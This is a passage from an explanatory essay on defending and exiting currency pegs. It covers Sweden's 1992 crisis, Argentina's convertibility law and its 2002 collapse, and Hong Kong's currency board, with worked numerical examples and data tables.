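| After a first budget agreement | 50% |
| After a second budget agreement | 24% |
| Late autumn | 11.5% |
| 19 November | The krona floats |

When Sweden's key interest rate rose to 75%, a government spokesman said, "The sky is the limit" (Marshall, 1992, *Key Swedish interest rate raised to 75%*). The calm that followed was brief. Soon after the cut to 20%, The Independent reported that the yield on three-month government bills had jumped by more than eight points to 27.5%, and that dealers were worried about political instability and devaluation.

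The 500% rate held off pressure on the peg for two months and led to a political agreement. Obstfeld writes that parliament had seemed far from a deal to reduce the deficit. Three days after the rise to 500%, the government and the Social Democratic opposition presented a joint package, according to the Riksbank's *1992*, a short official history. A second package followed. The agreements may have mattered more than the interest rate, since a 75% rate without an agreement had held off the pressure for less than a week. But 500% was also a much stronger signal, and the rate rise and the agreements came too close together to separate their effects.

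Accounts differ on how well the defence worked afterwards. The Riksbank's history describes confidence in the krona as largely exhausted, with money still leaving the country. Obstfeld's weekly figures show reserves recovering until the peg collapsed quite suddenly in mid-November. These figures are better evidence because they date from the time, while the Riksbank's history is a summary written after the defence had failed.

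In Obstfeld's view, economic pain accumulates, and the Swedish government had taken all it could when it defended the krona in September 1992. Very high interest rates had strained both private balance sheets and the state's. A tax reform had made households more sensitive to interest rates, so the high rates hurt them more than they once would have. The real interest rate rose from 1% to 2% in 1991 to more than 10% at times in 1992. When speculators returned, the Riksbank spent reserves instead of raising its interest rate to 500% again.

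The September attack fits Krugman's account of a probing attack. The November attack fits it less well, because in his model the second attack succeeds only after the gap has had time to widen, and only two months had passed. Masson and Drazen's mechanism explains the speed better, since the first defence had weakened borrowers and the government's resolve. But the exits of Britain and Italy had meanwhile made leaving less damaging to Sweden's reputation. Both changes made Sweden more likely to leave, so the Swedish case cannot show how much the damage from the first defence contributed.

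### What investors infer from a high interest rate

Even a 500% interest rate costs an overnight speculator little. Drazen argues that such a small cost cannot explain why some defences calm the market for months, or why others seem to make the selling worse. He looks for the explanation in what speculators learn from the government's choice of defence.

Selling borrowed reserves is cheap only if the peg survives, so a central bank that knows its reserves are low will prefer to raise interest rates. Speculators who cannot see the reserves may conclude from a rate rise that the government is determined but short of reserves.

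If investors are unsure about the public debt instead, a rate rise reassures them, because a heavily indebted government could hardly afford one. Drazen cites work by Stefan Hubrich, who found that countries under attack were more likely to tighten monetary policy if they had low reserves or low public debt. Both arguments predict this, but the finding does not show that investors were unaware of the reserves or the debt. By the same reasoning, Sweden's switch in November from using interest rates to using reserves would have suggested to investors that the government could no longer tolerate high rates.

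Drazen and Hubrich (2006), in *A Simple Test of the Effect of Interest Rate Defense*, looked for such mixed signals in eight European currencies, mostly using monthly data from 1989 to 1994. They compared overnight interest rates with surveys of professional forecasters' expectations for the following year. In every country, higher overnight rates coincided with higher expected interest rates in later months. This should support the currency, and it suggests that investors saw a commitment to defend it. In most countries, higher overnight rates also coincided with a higher risk premium, a weaker exchange rate expected a year ahead, or both.

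For Sweden, Denmark and Italy, these effects roughly cancelled out, and forecasts of the exchange rate a month ahead did not change significantly. The forecasts improved for Norway and Spain and worsened for Belgium, France and Ireland. An attack can also raise interest rates and worsen forecasts, and Drazen and Hubrich could only partly control for this. The pattern might also reflect damage to banks rather than a signal of hidden weakness. In either case, a defence that helps over the next month can make investors more doubtful about the peg a year ahead.

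Such offsetting effects may explain why a larger study by Aart Kraay, which Drazen and Hubrich quote, found "a striking lack of any systematic association" between interest rates and the outcome of attacks. They also found that small rate increases produced most of the effect on expectations. A government therefore has little reason to choose a very high rate if a moderate one would hold the peg.

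### Penalties on a government that cannot pay

In the models so far, a government willing to suffer enough could always have kept its peg. In *Tough Policies, Incredible Policies?* (2003), Alejandro Neut and Andrés Velasco argued that measures to punish default can lower a government's credibility when it may be forced to default against its will. The argument also applies to pegs, because devaluation reduces the real value of debts in the home currency and a government may be unable to avoid devaluing.

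Drazen's model also allows for forced exits, through a sudden loss of reserves after the government has decided to defend the peg. In simplified form, the chance that a peg ends is

chance of ending = c + (1 − c) × f

where c is the chance that the government chooses to leave, and f is the chance that events force out a government that wanted to stay.

As an invented example, suppose c is 20% and f is 5%, which gives the peg a 24% chance of ending. A new penalty on devaluation then cuts c to 5%. If f stays at 5%, the chance of ending falls to about 10%. If the penalty also raises f to 25%, the chance rises to about 29%, and the peg is less credible than it was before. The two effects cancel out if f rises to 20%.

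The argument therefore works only if the penalty makes forced exits more likely, by enough to outweigh the exits it deters. A fine that a government pays only after devaluing, and that changes nothing beforehand, cannot do this. But a penalty might persuade a government to keep the peg through a slump until it has spent its reserves and can no longer borrow. Or the penalty might be the harm that devaluation would do to people with dollar debts, as in Argentina, and fear of that harm could start a bank run while the peg was still in place.

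Penalties for leaving a peg can also fail when nothing forces the government to leave. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld found that an escape clause with a political penalty for using it can work well, but may just as well lead to outcomes far worse than those of an irrevocable peg, because a government with limited credibility cannot count on people to expect the good outcome.

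Neut and Velasco's argument does not fit Sweden in November 1992, where nothing forced the authorities to abandon the peg. A larger penalty for leaving it would probably have kept the krona pegged for longer, but would also have done more damage to Swedish banks and borrowers.

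## Argentina: raising the cost of exit

Unlike Sweden, Argentina could not leave its peg without ruining most of the people who had trusted it. By the late 1990s so many Argentines earned pesos and owed dollars that a devaluation threatened to bankrupt households, firms and banks together. Fear of that outcome helped keep the peso at one to the dollar for almost eleven years, through a bank run and more than three years of recession, but it also made the collapse in January 2002 far worse.

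### One peso, one dollar

Argentina fell into hyperinflation in 1989, after several failed attempts to stabilise prices. In February 1991 prices were still rising by 27% a month. On 27 March Congress passed the Convertibility Law, the work of the economy minister, Domingo Cavallo. The law fixed the dollar at 10,000 australes and required the central bank to back the whole monetary base with reserves. In January 1992 a new peso replaced the austral at 10,000 to one, which made one peso equal to one dollar. The law also banned peso contracts whose payments rose automatically with prices.

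The backing rule allowed up to a third of the reserves to consist of the Argentine government's own dollar bonds, counted at their market price. This gave the central bank a little room to create money for a troubled bank in exchange for government bonds. To back a monetary base of 90 pesos, it needed only 60 in hard dollars and could hold the other 30 in bonds. But such bonds lose value just when people start to doubt the government. If their price fell by 40%, the backing for those 90 pesos would drop to 78.

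The law also required the central bank to sell dollars at one peso each but not to buy them at that price, so the peso could legally rise. According to *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* (de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2003), Cavallo used to say that the only way out of the system was for the peso to become a strong international currency.

Inflation fell almost immediately, to 2.8% a month by May 1991, and the annual rate was close to zero by 1996. The economy grew by an average of nearly 6% a year from 1991 to 1998, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004). People also began to trust banks again, and deposits grew from 17% of national income at the end of 1994 to 26% four years later.

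The attack on the peso in 1995, after Mexico's devaluation, interrupted this progress. Bank deposits fell by almost 20% within a few weeks and the economy shrank by 2.8% that year, but the peg held and growth returned in 1996. Many observers took this as proof that the system was robust.

The authorities concluded that banks had to be able to survive a run with little help from the central bank. They closed weak banks and sold many owned by provincial governments. The number of banks fell from 166 in 1994 to 89 in 2000, while foreign-owned banks' share of assets rose from 15% to 73%. Banks had to keep 20% of most deposits in liquid form, and a group of foreign banks agreed to supply dollars against government bonds in an emergency. In 1998 a World Bank rating placed Argentina's bank regulation second only to Singapore's. De la Torre and colleagues estimated that the system could have lost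 about a third of its deposits without endangering the peg.

### How dollar debts came to protect the peg

Throughout the 1990s banks charged more for peso loans than for dollar loans, because lenders saw some chance of a devaluation despite the law. A firm offered a loan of 100,000 at 18% in pesos or 12% in dollars would save 6,000 a year by borrowing in dollars, as long as the peg held. Firms that sold only at home relied on dollar debt even more than exporters did. In 1998 and 1999 it made up roughly four-fifths of their debt on average, compared with about two-thirds for firms in industries that traded abroad.

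The authorities could have discouraged such borrowing, for instance by making banks hold more capital against dollar loans to people with peso incomes. De la Torre and colleagues argue that they held back because investors would have concluded that the government considered a devaluation possible. The government avoided issuing peso bonds at home for the same reason. It also let privatised utilities set their prices in dollars, to reassure owners who did not fully trust the peg.

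One banking rule may have unintentionally encouraged dollar loans. Banks had to hold more capital against loans with high interest rates, because a high rate was taken as a sign of a risky borrower. Under the scale used from January 2000, an ordinary loan at 18% required 10% more capital than one at 12%. Peso loans carried higher rates, so the rule treated a peso loan as riskier than a dollar loan to the same shopkeeper, although a devaluation would endanger only the dollar loan. Earlier versions used separate scales for the two currencies, but the authorities merged them just as fears of devaluation were growing.

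A hypothetical family illustrates what a devaluation would do. It earns 2,000 pesos a month and owes $50,000 on its flat, which it repays at $500 a month.

| Pesos per dollar | Debt in pesos | Monthly payment in pesos | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50,000 | 500 | 25% |
| 1.40 | 70,000 | 700 | 35% |
| 2.00 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3.40 | 170,000 | 1,700 | 85% |

The dollar cost 3.40 pesos at the end of 2002. At that rate the family stops paying, and its bank is in trouble too. Suppose the bank has lent $100 million and owes depositors $90 million. Its loans and deposits are both in dollars, so on paper it has no currency risk, but it becomes insolvent if it loses more than a tenth of its loans.

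Keeping the peg would still have hurt the family, because wages would have had to fall instead. If the family's pay fell by 13%, the same mortgage would take 29% of its income, up from 25%, which is painful but far below the 85% it would take after a devaluation.

De la Torre and colleagues compare Argentina's currency board to Hernán Cortés burning his ships so that his crew could not turn back. Its designers had not planned for dollar debts to discourage exit, but the more people owed in dollars, the more a devaluation would hurt, and the easier it became to believe that no government would choose one.

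Krugman's comparison of the costs of staying and leaving helps show the danger. In the earlier example, the exit cost was 150 and b, the harm done by each point of expected devaluation, was 0.5. Suppose dollar debts raise the exit cost to 600. They also raise b, say to 2, because depositors who expect a devaluation now also expect their banks to fail.

| | Exit cost | b | Largest gap the peg survives if people trust it | Largest gap if they expect a devaluation |
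|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few dollar debts | 150 | 0.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Many dollar debts | 600 | 2 | 24.5% | 8.2% |

A trusted peg can now survive a gap twice as large, while a distrusted peg is no safer than before. The range in which either outcome is possible has grown from 4 points to more than 16. With a smaller rise in b, the distrusted peg would also have become somewhat safer, and nobody has measured b for Argentina. But the pattern fits de la Torre and colleagues' observation that the extra interest on pesos was remarkably low in calm periods and jumped in turbulent ones. It also fits Neut and Velasco's warning about penalties on a government that may have to abandon its peg against its will.

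### From recession to default

Argentina's position worsened from August 1998, when Russia defaulted and investors withdrew from emerging markets. In January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, gave up its peg, and a dollar soon cost about 70% more in reais. The dollar was also rising against the euro, and the peso rose with it. The following figures come from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office.

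| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 3.8% | −3.4% | −0.8% | −4.4% | −10.9% |
| Change in consumer prices over the year | 0.7% | −1.8% | −0.7% | −1.5% | 41.0% |
| Government deficit, share of national income | 2.1% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% |
| Public debt, share of national income | 41% | 48% | 51% | 62% | – |
| Reserves, billions of dollars | 24.8 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
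| Pesos per dollar at year end | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

The peg was still so popular in 1999 that the main opposition party promised to keep it. Its candidate, Fernando de la Rúa, won the presidential election and took office that December. The currency was overvalued, the economy was shrinking and the debt was becoming hard to service. Every remedy for one of these problems would have made another worse. Devaluation would have helped exporters but made the dollar debt harder to repay, and higher taxes would have helped pay the debt but deepened the recession.

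De la Rúa's government raised taxes in January 2000, hoping that a smaller deficit would bring investors back. They stayed away, and in October the vice-president resigned over the handling of a bribery scandal. By the end of the year Argentina could no longer borrow from private lenders on normal terms. The government then announced an IMF-led rescue package of about $40 billion, which it called a shield. Only about $12 billion of this was new money.

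In March 2001 two economy ministers resigned within three weeks, and de la Rúa brought back Cavallo, who set out to revive growth directly. Several of his measures weakened the convertibility promise he had written ten years earlier.

In April 2001 Domingo Cavallo, the economy minister, proposed to tie the peso to a basket made up half of dollars and half of euros. The switch would happen when the euro reached one dollar, so it would not itself change the peso's value. After that, a 10% fall in the euro against the dollar would lower the peso by 5%. Congress approved the plan in June. Until the switch, the government paid exporters a subsidy and charged importers a duty, as if the basket were already in force. With the euro at 85 cents, the basket was worth 92.5 cents, so an exporter received about 1.08 pesos for each dollar. This ended the one-to-one rate for trade, and investors feared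 that the government would abandon it for bank deposits and debts as well.

Also in April, Cavallo pushed out the central bank's president, Pedro Pou, whom investors regarded as a strict guardian of the currency. A change to the bank's charter removed the limit on how many pesos it could create by lending to banks against government bonds. The government pressed banks to buy $2 billion of its bonds and let them count the bonds towards their required liquid reserves. Claims on the government rose from 15% of bank assets at the end of 2000 to more than 20% a year later, so a default would damage the banks more.

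In June the government exchanged bonds with a face value of about $30 billion for others that fell due later. The swap reduced the payments due soon, but investors accepted it only at very high interest rates. At 15% a year, postponing a $100 payment for five years means paying $201. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that such voluntary swaps, made during a crisis and without a credible economic plan, are expensive and unlikely to make a debt sustainable.

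On 10 July the government had to pay 14.1 percentage points more interest than the US Treasury to sell a short-term bond. It announced that it would spend only what it collected, and it cut federal wages by 13%. It could not extend the cut to provincial employees.

Governments that could neither borrow nor print pesos began to print substitutes. The province of Buenos Aires issued small-denomination bonds called patacones, and the federal government issued its own, called lecops. People could pay taxes with most of these notes at face value, so they circulated much like money and never traded more than 10% below the peso. The Convertibility Law's backing rule did not cover these quasi-monies, and they had no dollars behind them. At the end of 2001 they were worth 2.7 billion pesos, or 26% of the pesos in circulation, and by March 2002 the share was more than 37%.

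In February 2001 depositors began converting their pesos into dollars, often keeping the money in the banking system. From about August they began to take it out of the banks altogether. By November peso deposits had fallen by more than a third since December 2000, and total deposits by 19%. The banks had prepared for a larger loss, but some held far more liquid assets than others.

At the start of December Cavallo limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week per account. Argentines called this the *corralito*, or little fence, because people could still move money between accounts but could not freely withdraw it. The restriction disrupted ordinary payments across the country. Days later the IMF announced that it could not complete its next review of the programme, which cut off further loans. Riots followed, and de la Rúa resigned on 20 December. An interim president suspended payments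 on the foreign debt before the end of the month. Eduardo Duhalde took office on 2 January 2002 and ended the peg within days.

### Who paid for the exit

Duhalde's government first set the dollar at 1.40 pesos, but this devaluation immediately proved too small, and it soon let the peso float. The government also rewrote contracts, converting dollar loans into pesos at one to one and dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos to the dollar.

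The family with the mortgage now owed 50,000 pesos, worth less than $15,000 at the exchange rate of late 2002, before the inflation adjustment that the government imposed on many loans. A $10,000 bank deposit became a frozen balance of 14,000 pesos, worth about $4,100 at the same rate. The government promised to raise deposits in line with inflation, but even a full adjustment for 2002 would have brought the balance to only about $5,800.

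The two conversion rates also caused losses for the banks. The hypothetical bank with $100 million in loans and $90 million in deposits now had loans of 100 million pesos and deposits of 126 million pesos. Its capital had fallen from $10 million to minus 26 million pesos. The government promised to compensate banks with bonds, at an estimated cost of 14.6 billion pesos across the banking system, although it had just defaulted on its existing debt.

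The economy shrank by 10.9% in 2002, bringing the total fall in output since 1998 to nearly 20%. Unemployment rose from about 13% in 1998 to above 20%. The peso had lost about 70% of its dollar value by the end of 2002.

Dollar debts had made the peg believable because people assumed that the courts would enforce them after a devaluation. By converting those debts to pesos, the government shifted much of the cost of exit from borrowers to savers and taxpayers, so leaving the peg cost borrowers less than their contracts had suggested. But savers could anticipate this, and the fear of it gave them another reason to empty their accounts in 2001.

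### Competing explanations

Michael Mussa, a former chief economist of the IMF, blamed the crisis mainly on the budget in his 2002 account. Public debt rose from 28% of national income in 1992 to 41% in 1998, in years of strong growth when it should have been falling. The recorded deficits averaged only 1.7% of national income over those seven years, but they left out old obligations that the government was taking on, such as pensions that courts had ordered it to pay. These added more than 2% of national income a year to the debt from 1993 to 1999. Argentina missed the deficit targets it had agreed with the IMF every year from 1994.

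A debt of 41% of national income was not unusual in Latin America, though, so Mussa's explanation is incomplete. Part of the rest is that an overvalued peso made the government look more solvent than it was. Guillermo Perry and Luis Servén, whose estimates de la Torre and colleagues cite, thought the peso was overvalued by about 50% in 2000. If a country's dollar debt equals 50% of its national income at one peso to the dollar, it equals 75% at a sustainable rate of 1.50. Perry and Servén calculated that this adjustment added 24 percentage points to Argentina's debt ratio in 2001.

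Other economists see the rigid peg as the main cause of the crisis. The United States accounted for only about 15% of Argentina's trade, so a rise in the dollar could make Argentine goods too expensive almost everywhere else. Falling prices in Argentina were supposed to correct this, but they fell by only about 1.3% a year from 1999 to 2001. At that pace, if prices abroad rose by 2% a year, removing a 50% overvaluation would have taken about twelve years. Not everyone accepts that the peso was overvalued, but de la Torre and colleagues point out that a widespread belief that it was would have been enough to frighten investors away.

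Guillermo Calvo, Alejandro Izquierdo and Ernesto Talvi gave most weight to a sudden stop, an abrupt fall in foreign lending to emerging markets after Russia's default. A country that can no longer borrow abroad has to import less or export more, which is harder if it trades little. To close an external deficit of 5% of national income through imports alone, a country has to cut them by half if they are 10% of national income, but only by an eighth if they are 40%. Argentina's external deficit was 4.9% of national income in 1998, and its imports and exports together came to only about 16%.

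The timing counts against the shock from abroad as the main cause. Argentina's external deficit was still 4.2% of national income in 1999 and 3.1% in 2000, and its reserves hardly changed until 2001, so foreign money was still coming in. Perry and Servén found that Argentina suffered less than other Latin American countries from the 1999 slowdown, and that the sharp reversal of 2000 and 2001 had mainly domestic causes. The shock helped to start the recession, but it does not explain the collapse three years later.

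Steve Hanke and Kurt Schuler, two advocates of currency boards, claim that Argentina never had a true one, so its collapse is weak evidence about currency boards in general. They are right about the law, which let Argentina's central bank hold government bonds and refuse to buy dollars at one peso, as a classical board could not. The central bank also kept some power to lend to banks, and this power became unlimited in April 2001.

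That change frightened investors, although the bank's lending against government paper never passed the old limit of a third of reserves. The recession had begun almost three years earlier, when the original rules were still intact. Under a stricter board, the peso would still have risen with the dollar, families would still have owed dollars, and governments short of cash could still have printed quasi-monies. De la Torre and colleagues think governments would have printed them even if Argentina had adopted the dollar outright. Hong Kong's currency board has survived even though it also departs from the textbook rules.

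The bank run is a more direct test of what people feared. De la Torre and colleagues studied monthly deposits at the 50 largest banks. From 1997 to 1999, depositors withdrew more from banks with more bad loans. In 2000 and 2001, withdrawals no longer depended much on such differences between banks, or on how much each bank had lent to the government. Peso deposits fell when the interest premium on pesos rose, which suggests that the run began as a flight from the currency. Withdrawals of dollar time deposits followed fear of a government default more closely. This evidence is only suggestive, because the equations explain only a small part of the month-to-month changes and the two fears grew together.

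The IMF Independent Evaluation Office identifies the underlying weakness as the combination of loose budgets and a rigid peg. This seems the most convincing general explanation. Argentina could have borrowed its way through the recession if it had run surpluses in the good years, and it could have sustained larger deficits with a floating currency. But neither weakness explains the scale of the disaster without the dollar debts, which kept the government from abandoning the peg in 1999 or 2000, when the debt was smaller and the banks were still sound.

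### Why nobody planned an exit

The IMF had supported Argentina through five successive programmes since 1991. In October 1998 its managing director, appearing alongside President Carlos Menem, called the country's recent experience "exemplary". By 1999 IMF staff were privately studying how Argentina might leave the peg. They did not raise the subject with the government or the IMF's board, partly because they feared that a leak would trigger an attack on the peg.

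In its 2004 evaluation, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office judges that the IMF's decision to lend more in January 2001 was defensible, since the recession might have been temporary, but faults the IMF for having no plan in case it was not. The office is harsher about the loans approved in May and September 2001, which took the IMF's total commitment to $22 billion. By then many at the IMF thought that the debt, the exchange rate or both were unsustainable. The IMF could have used some of that money to soften an exit instead of delaying it.

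The evaluators admit that this verdict has the benefit of hindsight, and they could not see the records of private talks between the IMF's management and its largest member governments. It is also unclear how the IMF could have planned openly. Argentina's government refused to discuss alternatives for the same reason that it had refused to discourage dollar loans. Any visible preparation for a devaluation would have made one seem more likely. Officials have very little room to plan for an exit when a peg depends on people believing that exit won't happen. The evaluators recommend agreeing at the start of a crisis on the signs that would show a strategy had failed.

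### Less destructive ways out

De la Torre and colleagues compare what Argentina did with three other ways of leaving the one-to-one system.

| Exit | People who earn pesos and owe dollars | Savers with dollar deposits | Can the exchange rate adjust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float and leave contracts alone | Ruined quickly | Keep their claims, but on banks that may fail | Yes |
| Convert contracts to pesos, then float (Argentina's choice) | Largely protected | Lose much of their savings | Yes |
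| Replace the peso with the dollar | Squeezed slowly as wages fall | Keep their dollars | No |
| Convert contracts to dollars and float a new currency for payments | Hurt as the new currency falls | Keep their dollars | Partly |

They consider the forced conversion the worst of these. It left depositors with a mass of peso deposits that they wanted to change back into dollars at once, which pushed the peso down further. Argentines also learned from it that the government could rewrite any contract.

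Adopting the dollar before 2001 might have prevented the run. In Ecuador, deposits began to recover as soon as the government announced in January 2000 that it would adopt the dollar, although it was in default and many large banks were insolvent. But Ecuador's experience makes the option look better than it was for Argentina, because Ecuador adopted the dollar after its own currency had collapsed, when its goods were already cheap. Argentina would have locked in an exchange rate that made its goods expensive, in the middle of a recession.

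The economists therefore favour the last option in the table, which builds on how Argentines used their money. Argentines saved largely in dollars but paid for everyday things in pesos, and less than 10% of the money in their current accounts was in dollars. The government could have permanently converted savings and loans into dollars, then merged the pesos and quasi-monies into a new floating currency. Wages and public spending could then have fallen in dollar terms without years of deflation.

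No country had tried this, and it would not have rescued the family with the mortgage, which would have earned the new currency but still owed dollars. The economists accept that some banks would have failed. They argue that borrowers and lenders would have borne the losses under the contracts they had signed, and that savers would have had less reason to withdraw their deposits. The size of those losses depends on how far the new currency would have fallen, which nobody can know.

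Uruguay handled its own bank run in 2002 less drastically. The authorities used their dollars to pay current accounts at troubled banks in full and postponed repayment of time deposits, but kept both in their original currency. Everyday payments could continue, and savers had to wait for their money instead of losing most of it.

### The peso in late 2026

Argentina has not returned to a hard peg. In 2025, under a new IMF programme, it eased most of its exchange controls and let the peso float within a band. The IMF (2025) said the change had gone smoothly. The band's limits at first moved apart by 1% a month. Since 1 January 2026 they have moved each month by the inflation rate of two months earlier, under the rule set out in the central bank's *Deepening the monetary aggregates framework* (BCRA, 2025). The bank also began buying dollars to rebuild its reserves.

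Prices rose by 2.2% in October 2026, so the upper limit for the dollar rises by the same percentage in December, to about 2,033 pesos, while the lower limit falls to about 683 (El Destape, *Nueva banda cambiaria*, 2026). On 4 December the dollar closed at 1,621 pesos, the peso's weakest close in 12 months (Fernández, *Argentine Banks Rally as Peso Slips to 1,621*, 2026). The peso could therefore lose roughly another fifth of its value before the central bank had to defend it.

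Because the band's limit rises with inflation, it cannot lock Argentina into an ever more expensive peso, as the one-to-one rule did. But the peso has become expensive again within the band. According to The Rio Times' *Argentina's Steady Peso Revives Dollar Talk* (2026), the dollar rose by 6.8% against the peso in the year to early November while Argentine prices rose by 33.4%, which made Argentine goods about 25% more expensive in dollars. In late November, Perfil's *El FMI no pondrá obstáculos en el año electoral* (2026) reported that the IMF would keep pressing for a more flexible exchange rate but was unlikely to withhold money before the 2027 elections.

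## Hong Kong: a currency board that has survived

Hong Kong has held its dollar at or near 7.80 to the US dollar since October 1983. Its currency board began eight years before Argentina's and has outlasted it by almost 25 years. To keep the peg, Hong Kong went through more than five years of falling prices. In 1998 the government also defended the peg by buying shares, which currency boards do not normally do.

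### A peg that began in a panic

Hong Kong let its dollar float in 1974. In September 1982 Britain and China began negotiating over the territory's future, and as the talks went badly people moved their savings out. The price of a US dollar rose from about HK$6 when the talks began to a peak of HK$9.60 on 24 September 1983. Shoppers emptied supermarket shelves, and some shops began quoting prices in US dollars.

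The economist John Greenwood had argued that nothing anchored the currency, and the government adopted a version of his plan. In Hong Kong, commercial banks issue the banknotes. From 17 October 1983, a bank that wanted to issue HK$7.8 million in notes had to pay US$1 million into the Exchange Fund, the government's reserve fund. The bank could get the money back at the same rate by withdrawing the notes.

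This guarantee covered only banknotes. Anyone selling a bank deposit got the market rate, which the plan's designers expected to stay near 7.80 because banks could profit from any gap between the two rates. That trade was too cumbersome to keep the market rate near 7.80 by itself, so for the next 15 years officials also steered the rate, with considerable discretion.

### Following one sale through the system

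Today the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which has run the system since 1993, promises to buy Hong Kong dollars from banks at 7.85 to the US dollar and to sell them at 7.75. The market sets the exchange rate between those limits.

Suppose an investment fund sells HK$785 million to its bank when the exchange rate has already reached HK$7.85 per US dollar. The bank sells the Hong Kong dollars to the HKMA, which pays US$100 million from its reserves and deducts HK$785 million from the clearing account the bank uses to pay other banks. No other bank receives that money, so the banks together have HK$785 million less in their clearing accounts. Banks that run short compete to borrow, which raises the interest rate banks charge one another and so discourages further selling.

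A sale of this kind took place on 25 June 2025, during New York trading hours. According to HKMA (2025), banks asked the authority to buy HK$9.42 billion, for which it paid US$1.2 billion at HK$7.85 to the US dollar. On 27 June the banks' clearing balances fell from about HK$173.5 billion to HK$164.1 billion.

These balances are a small part of what Hong Kong counts as its monetary base. At the end of 2025, according to the HKMA's *Monetary Stability*, the base included about HK$649 billion in notes and coins, HK$54 billion in clearing balances and HK$1,337 billion in bills and notes that the HKMA issues. A bank that runs short can pledge the bills to the HKMA to borrow Hong Kong dollars overnight. Since US dollars already back the bills, this lending does not break the backing rule.

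A formula sets the base rate for such loans at half a percentage point above the bottom of the US Federal Reserve's target range or at an average of recent interbank rates, whichever is higher.

### The double bet of 1998

When the Asian financial crisis reached Hong Kong, the promise at 7.85 did not yet exist, and banks could not easily borrow overnight against bills. On 23 October 1997, banks that had sold Hong Kong dollars did not have enough in their clearing accounts to deliver them. The overnight interest rate briefly reached about 280%, and share prices fell by 10% in a day. The peg held, but speculators had seen that they could make money in the stock market by attacking the currency.

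By August 1998 some hedge funds had borrowed Hong Kong dollars months ahead, while interest rates were moderate, and had sold Hang Seng index futures, a position that gains value when share prices fall. They then sold the Hong Kong dollars, expecting this to shrink the monetary base, push interest rates up sharply and lower share prices. The funds could therefore profit even if the peg survived. High interest rates, the currency board's main defence, hardly hurt sellers who had already borrowed.

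Officials later estimated that the funds had borrowed more than HK$30 billion, at an interest cost of about HK$4 million a day, and held about 80,000 futures contracts. Each contract gained HK$50 for every point the index lost, so a 1,000-point fall would earn the funds HK$4 billion. If the fall took 100 days, the interest would equal only a tenth of the gain.

The government first stopped the sales from shrinking the monetary base. It was running a budget deficit and needed Hong Kong dollars, so the HKMA bought them on its behalf and put them back into the banking system. This was close to the sterilisation that ordinary central banks practise.

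The government also began buying shares on 14 August, the day after the Hang Seng index closed at 6,660, 60% below its peak a year earlier. Over two weeks it spent about HK$118 billion (US$15 billion), roughly a sixth of Hong Kong's foreign reserves, on shares of the companies in the index. The index closed at 7,829 on 28 August, when the month's futures contracts expired.

Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that he doubted the purchases would work and thought they would erode the authorities' credibility. Milton Friedman, who had long held up Hong Kong as a model of free markets, called them insane. Critics pointed out that the government now owned large stakes in companies it regulated. Their more basic objection was that a currency board is supposed to let an outflow raise interest rates, and the government had stepped in because it disliked the result.

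Officials replied that they were defending the board against people who had learned to exploit it. That fairly describes the double bet, but it is less clear how much of the fall in share prices the bet caused, since markets were falling across Asia. International regulators who studied the episode for the Financial Stability Forum found large hedge-fund positions in both the currency and stock markets, but did not agree on whether the funds had manipulated prices.

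The government had departed from the rules, as its critics said, but they were wrong about the damage. The speculators did not return on that scale, and the government later sold most of the shares at a profit, starting with a public offering in November 1999. The government was also lucky that Russia defaulted on 17 August, several hedge funds took heavy losses, and the Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates at the end of September. Nobody can say whether the share purchases would have been enough without these events.

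Hong Kong could make the purchases only because its reserves were several times its monetary base, which left it money to spend beyond what it needed to back its currency.

### Rules that came after the attack

On 5 September 1998, a week after the share purchases ended, the HKMA announced seven technical measures. The most important was a promise to every licensed bank to convert the Hong Kong dollars in its clearing account into US dollars at HK$7.75 per US dollar. Until then, officials had decided for themselves when to support the market rate. From April 1999 the HKMA moved this rate by a hundredth of a Hong Kong cent a day, and after 500 days it reached 7.80, the rate for banknotes.

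The other main change let banks borrow overnight against Exchange Fund bills as often as they needed to, which made a repeat of the 280% rate much less likely. In Krugman's comparison, it reduced b, the harm done by each point of expected devaluation, and so made the peg less vulnerable to fear of devaluation. It also weakened the automatic adjustment a little, since an outflow now raised interest rates by less. To limit this borrowing, the HKMA promised to issue new bills only when money flowed in to back them.

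Merton Miller, a Nobel laureate in economics, had wanted the government to go further and sell options that would pay their holders if the currency fell. The government would then have owed money after a devaluation, which would have made the peg more expensive to abandon. The government turned the idea down.

There was still no limit on how far the currency could rise. In 2003 investors who expected China to revalue the renminbi bought Hong Kong dollars as a substitute, and the US dollar fell to about HK$7.70. In May 2005 the HKMA promised to sell Hong Kong dollars at 7.75, which left speculators very little to gain by betting on a rise. It also moved the weak-side limit from 7.80 to 7.85.

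The authorities still have some discretion. The HKMA may trade inside the band and has at times issued extra bills to absorb surplus cash. No rule prevents the government from buying shares again.

### Falling prices instead of a falling currency

After July 1997 most of Hong Kong's neighbours let their currencies drop. Hong Kong did not, so it could become cheaper only through lower prices and wages.

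Output fell by nearly 6% in 1998. Consumer prices fell from late that year until the middle of 2004, by about 15% in all. Unemployment rose from just over 2% in 1997 to more than 8% in the summer of 2003, after the SARS epidemic emptied shops and hotels.

Deflation raised the real cost of debt. A borrower paying 8% interest while prices fell by 4% was paying about 12% in real terms. Home prices fell by about two-thirds between 1997 and 2003. A family that had bought a HK$4 million flat with a HK$2.8 million mortgage could find the flat worth less than HK$1.4 million. By mid-2003 about 106,000 households, more than a fifth of those with mortgages, owed more than their homes were worth.

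Singapore, also a small, open financial centre, is a rough comparison. It manages its currency against a basket of currencies and let it fall by about a sixth against the US dollar. Its output fell by about 2% in 1998 and its consumer prices barely moved. The peg does not explain the whole difference, since Hong Kong's property bubble had been larger and would have burst under any currency system. Part of Hong Kong's deflation was falling rents, which carry a heavy weight in its price index.

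Still, Hong Kong adjusted faster than Argentina. Its prices fell by about 3% a year from 1999 to 2003, against 1.3% in Argentina. With prices abroad rising by 2.5% a year, Hong Kong could close a 20% price gap in about three and a half years, compared with five at Argentina's pace.

### Both limits in one summer

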